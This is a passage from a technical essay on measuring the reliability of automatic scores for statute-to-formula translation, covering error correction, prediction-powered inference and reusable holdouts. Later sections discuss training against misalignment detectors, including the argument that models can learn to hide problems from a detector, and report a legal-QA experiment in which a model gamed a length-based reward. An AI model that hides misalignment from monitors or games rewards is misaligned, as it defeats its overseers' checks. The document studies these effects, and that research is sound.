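| CriticLean-14B | 81.7% | 68.0% | 56.0% |

These four judges score within about three points of each other on ConsistencyCheck, but they are 24 points apart on graduate statements, where gpt-oss-120b falls from first place to third. GPT-5.2 had an advantage there because its instructions included examples from the same textbooks, though even with those instructions gpt-oss-120b reached only 65.0%. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who wants to judge formulas for statutes would have to measure accuracy on statutes.

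### From a flag rate to a fault rate

If a developer knows how often a score errs, simple algebra can correct the total. Let the detection rate be the share of faulty formulas that the score flags, and the false-alarm rate the share of faithful ones that it flags. Flags come from both groups, so

flag rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

where the true rate is the share of formulas that are faulty. Solving for it gives

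true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language-model judges. For the 15.1% of passing rules that the NLI model flagged, an assumed detection rate of 80% leads to these results:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated share of faulty formulas | Share of flags that are false alarms |
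|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 29% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 61% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 99% |

Depending on the false-alarm rate, the same flag rate could mean that almost one formula in five is faulty or that almost none are. A false-alarm rate above 15.1% would give a negative estimate of the share of faulty formulas, suggesting that the assumed rates are wrong or that chance has distorted the flag rate. The annotator's figure of 7% would fit a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

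In practice, the error rates have to come from human labels, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the correction divides by the difference, 0.7. If people labelled 100 faithful and 100 faulty formulas to measure the two rates, the estimate of 7.3% would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If they instead read 200 random formulas and counted the faulty ones, the margin would be under 4 points. Finding 100 faulty formulas to label would also mean reading well over a thousand.

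In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to use the same number of human labels. The labels can measure a judge's error rates, which the correction needs, or they can be used to count faults directly. The comparison assumes that the judge can score unlimited outputs for free. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction ever to be more precise than the direct count. By their formula, a fault rate of 7% would require an accuracy of about 94.5%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between pairs of chatbot answers was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

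A flag rate of zero could mean that there are no faults or that the score cannot detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in one batch when evaluating customer-service-style transaction agents. It concludes that, without independent human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate.

### How can a few human labels correct many scores?

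Prediction-powered inference makes better use of human labels. People label a random sample of the outputs, while the score covers every output. Comparing the labels with the scores on that sample shows how much the score overcounts or undercounts on average.

For example, suppose an NLI model flags 15% of several thousand rules. People read a random sample of 100, of which the model flagged 17, and find 8 faulty formulas. The model overcounted by 9 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the whole collection is 15 − 9, or 6%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the model's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

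A refined version, called PPI++, starts from the human result and adjusts it only partly:

estimate = faults in the sample + w × (flags in the rest − flags in the sample)

All the quantities are shares, and the weight w depends on how informative the score is. At w = 0 the score has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula reduces to the basic method. The best weight is about 0.36 when 7% of formulas are faulty, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. With that weight, the estimate in the example becomes 8 − 0.36 × 2, or about 7.3%.

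With those error rates and an unlimited number of scored rules, the NLI model's scores would make 100 human labels about as informative as 134, even though most of its flags are wrong. If the scores were useless, the best weight to give them would be zero, and the developer would be left with the result from the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs. The 25 rules in the roundtrip study would need reweighting to meet this assumption, because 44% of them had failed the solver's check, compared with about 15% of all rules in the Claude runs.

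Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if faults are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the rest of the data. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in that case, provided the score's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

### Which rules should people read?

Reviewers can also use the flags to choose which results to read. Suppose again that 7.3% of the 378 passing results have a faulty formula, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. The 57 flagged results would then include about 22 of the 28 faulty formulas, whereas 57 results chosen at random would include about four. More than half of the flags would still be false alarms, but each would take only the time needed to read a formula, with no risk of a damaging rewrite.

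A less accurate score helps less. A score with a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of about 14% would produce the same number of flags, but only about eight of them would be on faulty formulas. That is still twice as many as a reader would find by checking the same number of formulas at random.

People should also read some unflagged rules to learn what the score misses. A reviewer could read all 57 flagged rules and a random 60 of the 321 unflagged ones. If the reviewer found 22 faulty formulas among the flagged rules and one in the unflagged sample, the estimated total would be 22 + 321/60, or about 27. The reviewer should not know which rules were flagged, because that could influence the judgement.

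The solver's verdict can also help decide which results to read first. The 23 that failed its check and also drifted are sensible ones to start with.

### When do comparisons between groups survive the noise?

If a score has the same detection and false-alarm rates in two groups, subtracting one group's flag-rate equation from the other's gives

difference in flag rates = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × difference in true rates

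As long as the score is better than chance, the group with more faults will therefore tend to have more flags. Random errors average out over many rules, but not for a single rule. With the rates assumed above, a flag on a passing rule is right only 39% of the time, but comparing the passing and failing groups still shows which has more faults.

In this case, noise makes the groups look more alike than they are. After correction, the flag rates of 15.1% and 30.7% become fault rates of 7.3% and 29.6%, so failing rules would be about four times as likely to be faulty, rather than twice as likely. The annotator's rates of 7% and 27% are close to these, but with 25 formulas the match may be luck.

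The comparison can fail badly if the error rates differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge Mistral Large was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's.

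| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts confidently favour the wrong model. Correcting them with error rates shared across groups more than doubles the mistake, because the formula divides by a small number. Only PPI++ clearly favours the right model, but it exaggerates the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each group, and making weaker claims if the rates are poor or differ between groups.

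Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one set of items also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review items and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper assumes that the classifier errs equally often on those, and calls this plausible but untested. Chen and colleagues argue that ReForm's gains are too large to be noise in the judge's verdicts. That rules out random error, but the judge could still be more lenient towards one system's style.

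The roundtrip comparison has a weakness here because the solver's check and the NLI score both depend on the same back-translation. If that sentence is garbled, the rule is likely to fail the solver's check and be scored as having drifted, even though its first formula is right. Claude named back-translation as the faulty step in 21% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 8% on wildlife rules, so this probably happens in some cases. Difficult rules could add to the effect. Long, complicated rules may be harder to translate, and *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to do worse at inference when sentences are longer and share fewer words.

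Unequal false-alarm rates could explain the whole gap in flag rates. If 7.3% of formulas were faulty in both groups, a false-alarm rate of 10% among passing rules and 27% among failing ones would produce the observed flag rates. Human reviewers could settle the question without the NLI score by reading the formulas for all 75 failing results and 100 of the passing ones. If they found fault rates of 27% and 7%, the difference would be too large to be due to chance.

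## How much can a diagnostic be used before it becomes a target?

An obvious objection to keeping a score out of training and repair is that computing the score is useful only if someone changes something because of it. The score then influences the outputs, which is already a form of optimisation.

The objection is right that any use of a diagnostic creates some pressure, but the pressure can be very small. It depends on how much the person or program acting on the score learns from it, and on what they can change. A developer who uses one flag rate to decide whether to release a translator makes one decision, while a repair loop that receives a score for every draft of every rule can make thousands of adjustments to improve the score.

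Deciding when to stop is a mild use of a diagnostic. Neth suggests optimising a proxy only until the true value, judged separately, starts to fall. This requires knowing whether the true value is rising or falling, but not by how much. In the roundtrip system, a developer could compute the NLI flag rate after each round and end repairs if it went up. The flag rate would then determine when repairs stop, but not how the system rewrites any rule. Neth concedes that this strategy may not find the best result, or even improve on the starting point, because the true value can fall immediately. Noise in the flag rate would also sometimes stop a useful repair or let a harmful one continue.

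People can also use a diagnostic to revise a system's vocabulary. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that reduces each user's query to labels such as intent and formality, because privacy rules prevent developers from reading the query. A language model writes a new query from the labels, and a classifier labels the new query. Where the two sets of labels disagree, developers revise the list of labels rather than individual queries. This still puts some pressure on the diagnostic, because merging two labels that the classifier confuses always improves agreement, even if the distinction mattered. Merging two predicates in a schema for statutes would have the same effect.

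### How a score leaks into a system that never trained on it

Developers often do the optimising by hand. Suppose a developer tries 20 translation prompts, scores each on the same 150 rules and keeps the one with the fewest NLI flags. If every prompt really leads to flags on 15% of rules, chance moves each measured rate by about 3 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 would be around 10%. The actual drop would be somewhat smaller, because the prompts are scored on the same rules and their rates tend to rise and fall together. Even so, much of the apparent improvement would vanish on new rules. Choosing a threshold, a model version or the categories that count as drift after reading the score leaks information in the same way.

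In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for 11 open-weight models on exam questions in mathematics and law. An automatic tuner produced a shortlist of prompts for each model. When the researchers picked the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner.

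That range probably exaggerates the inflation, because the reference value gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, and the best prompt may be better than the average one. The same experiment also included a fairer comparison. Picking the prompt on half the questions, scoring it on the other half and averaging over repeated splits gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than reusing the same questions. An error of that size matters when two options are close. For the model GLM-4 in mathematics, the default prompt scored 25.5%. With one tuning budget, the tuned prompt scored 25.7% on reused questions but only 24.8% on separate ones.

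### The reusable holdout

The usual protection is a holdout set, data that the developer sets aside to check the final result. The holdout stops being independent once the result of that check influences the next attempt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues write in *The reusable holdout* that the only known safe approach had been to collect a fresh holdout each time. This is expensive, so people often reuse the old one.

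*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the longer 2015 paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, demonstrates the danger using random data. The training set and the holdout each contain 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation, and combines 500 of them into a classifier. It scores over 63% on both sets. Each attribute was checked on the holdout, but about 500 of 10,000 random attributes will pass in both sets by chance, and the classifier combines their chance correlations with the label.

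Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can ask for any average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of rules that an NLI model flags. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the sets roughly agree.
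3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures no single example has much effect on an answer. The idea comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data. In the experiment with random labels, the accuracies from Thresholdout were within about 4 points of the truth. When 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

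Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be close to the true value for the whole population, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size.

This guarantee requires more data than small collections have. Under the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million holdout examples, even if the budget allows only one failure. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

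Another result in the paper is more helpful for judging how much a developer can safely learn. Suppose that a fixed check on an untouched holdout misleads with probability p. After k yes-or-no answers, the probability that the next check misleads is at most

2^k × p

because there are only 2^k possible sequences of answers that could have shaped the next question. With 2,000 rules, p is at most 0.009% for an error of 5 points or more in the flag rate. After ten answers, the limit is 1,024 times as high, at 9.3%. But if the developer would have stopped after a second failure, only 11 sequences are possible, and the limit is 0.1%.

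A developer can therefore work freely on one set of rules and occasionally ask a colleague who keeps a second set whether a result still holds there. The colleague should answer yes or no, and replace the second set after a few failures.

This protects only against luck in the choice of rules. It keeps the NLI flag rate on the holdout close to the rate on all similar rules, but it doesn't bring either rate closer to the share of faulty formulas. If a new prompt makes back-translations copy the statute's wording, the NLI model will overrate them on fresh rules too.

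### Has reusing one test set done much harm?

In ordinary machine learning, choosing training settings on the test set seems to do little damage. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they picked the best of 30 training settings twice, once using a separate validation set and once using the test set.

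Choosing settings on the test set inflated the reported accuracy, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the image collection CIFAR-10, choosing settings with and without the test set gave the same accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because the settings chosen were the same. The ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set, but comparing a model tuned that way with one tuned properly would still be unfair.

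These results are less reassuring for a score like NLI. Fregonara and colleagues measured accuracy against correct labels, so a prompt could score too high only by luck. An NLI model also makes systematic mistakes, and a developer who tries enough prompts may find one that scores higher because of them.

The effect of reusing a test set also depends on how detailed the feedback is. One explanation for the mild effects is that developers respond only to clear new records, and these reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more systems can then be the best at something. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria grows as fast as that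 logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of systems, each of which randomly split the questions between two models, and then combined these systems according to the feedback. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. A false winner is a final system that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

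| Feedback to the attacker | False winners | Gap between reused and held-out scores that one trial in ten exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 48.5% | 4.1 points |
| All task scores of any system that no earlier one dominates | 95.2% | 8.4 points |

This was a deliberate attack with at least 2,048 submissions per trial, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, the roundtrip study reports its NLI results in six categories for each statute and model, and a developer who wants to keep using that score as a check would do better to look at a single number rather than the full breakdown.

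A test set can also leak into training data without anyone acting on its results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have no task-specific training, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the reproduced questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. A published set of statutes with correct formulas could leak in the same way.

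### Testing a model with a detector or training against it

AI safety researchers face a similar choice with detectors of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. MacDermott's 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that using a detector to accept or reject finished models is a good idea, but training against it is "doomed".

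Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a bad model, and that a detector catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 bad ones and 855 good ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being bad.

Suppose developers add the detector's result to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that every bad model that fails the test is very similar to some bad model that passes it. Training can then change a bad model just enough to pass without making it good. If every model learns to pass, the chance that a passing model is bad stays at 10%. Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide a problem instead of removing it.

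MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence is a decent test, but if a poster announces the sentence in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

Developers may discard a model that fails the check and train another. If each attempt is an independent draw from the same process, a model that eventually passes still has a 2.3% chance of being bad, however many failed before it, because rejecting failures does not change how well the check works on the next model.

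A reply to the post points out that in practice the attempts are related. Suppose half of all training methods produce bad models 2% of the time and the other half 18% of the time, which also averages 10%. A failure is then evidence that the developers are using one of the worse methods. If they retrain with the same method, a model that passes after one failure has a 3.3% chance of being bad, and one that passes after three failures has a 4.2% chance. Retranslating a single difficult statute can carry a far higher risk, because the model may never get it right.

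The risk also grows if developers use the detector's findings to decide what to change, because they are then searching for a model that passes, although more slowly than training would. If this search reduced the share of bad models that the detector catches from 80% to 40%, a model that passed would have a 6.6% chance of being bad. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation usually involves some such search, but regards it as much closer to random retries than to training.

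### When is training on the signal the better choice?

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a signal can also make bad models rarer. As with the roundtrip check, Bayes' rule implies that a pass multiplies the odds that a model is good by P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad).

Training on the detector may reduce this factor to 1, which makes a pass worthless as evidence, but it may also raise the odds that a model is good before it is tested. In the example, those odds are 9 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by 4.75, to about 43 to 1. If training made the detector useless but cut the share of bad models from 10% to 2%, the odds would be 49 to 1. Training that makes the detector useless therefore still improves the final odds in this example if it brings the share of bad models below 2.3%.

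The reply gives several reasons why this might happen. A weak model early in training may not be able to fake a good result, so rewarding good behaviour at that stage could produce lasting habits. A developer who can afford only one large training run can't discard a failure, so they should care more about getting a good model the first time than about detecting a bad one. Ordinary training objectives also contain many rough proxies for good behaviour already. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses training on signals from a model's written reasoning, similarly argues that rewarding proxies for desired behaviour can help produce it, and cites current language models as a sign of this.

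This is a strong argument against a blanket ban. In autoformalisation, too, training on a judge's verdict has been accompanied by higher human ratings of the translations. But once nearly every model passes, developers can no longer use the detector to tell whether 2% or 10% of them are bad. They may have improved the models or merely stopped the detector from working, and they would need another measure to tell which. A sensible compromise is to train on some signals and reserve the most reliable ones for the final check, much as some autoformalisation teams use separate judges for training and evaluation.

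### A diagnostic that failed without being rewarded

Keeping a score out of the reward does not protect it if the reward favours the same features the score measures. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for how lawyerly its answers looked. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and total words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right.

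On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers. It was supposed to write "Yes" or "No" on the last line, and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward for length kept rising beyond that limit. The model learned to use all 256 tokens, which probably cut off many responses before the last line. Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that it also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

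During training they recorded a diagnostic called the Confidence Theater Score, which ran from 0 to 1 and never affected the model. They designed it to measure how lawyerly a response looked, using the same three features as the reward, but it depended almost entirely on length. Before training, it varied between 0.44 and 0.99 on a smaller set of 84 questions. After training, almost all responses scored close to 0.99 and almost all were wrong, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

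The diagnostic was only weakly related to correctness before training, so that relationship had little room to weaken. The diagnostic was still partly useful. Its average on the 320 questions rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which could have warned a developer who knew that high values meant showy writing, but a developer who read it as a measure of quality would have seen an improvement. The experiment used one model, one training run and an unusually tight length limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

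Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors. Their data also show that independence is not enough if the diagnostic is weak. One of their checks tested whether citations had a plausible form. For case names, it required only that each party's name have at least three characters, and all 12 case names that they extracted from the trained model's responses passed. Two simpler measures revealed the failure. One compared answers with the known correct ones, and the other counted how many responses contained an answer at all. Neither depended on the features that the reward counted.

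### How independent is the NLI score?

A diagnostic can be independent of a target in its inputs, in the model that computes it and in its errors. Independent errors matter most, and different inputs and models are useful mainly because they make shared errors less likely. Suppose developers apply two detectors like the one above and accept a model only if it passes both. The chance that an accepted model is bad falls from 2.3% to 0.5% if the detectors err independently, but stays at 2.3% if they always err on the same models.

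Amrollahi and colleagues computed the NLI score with BART-large, while Claude and GPT-5.2 wrote and repaired the translations. Using a separate model for scoring is a good choice because the scorer is then unlikely to share a given quirk of Claude's.

The inputs overlap more, because the solver's check and the NLI score both depend on the same back-translation. The diagnoser in the repair loop also reads both texts that the NLI model later compares. If its diagnoses favour back-translations close to the statute's wording, repair could raise the NLI score even though the loop never uses that score. Claude seldom named the back-translation as the faulty step, which limits this effect in its runs.

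Dropped conditions are the weakest point, because they are hard to detect with either the solver or the NLI score. Both checks could accept the shortened school-bus rule, so their agreement adds little evidence that no condition is missing.

Test cases written by a lawyer would be more independent. The lawyer could describe situations and decide what the statute requires in each before seeing any formula. Someone could then express the facts in the schema's predicates. For the bus rule, one case would be a stopped bus with its signal off, where other drivers have no duty to stop. A solver could check this case exactly, and the shortened rule would fail it. The method takes time and covers only situations that the lawyer thinks of. As with any other diagnostic, the developer would also have to keep some cases out of the repair loop, because a loop that received the failed cases might correct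 the formula for those cases alone.
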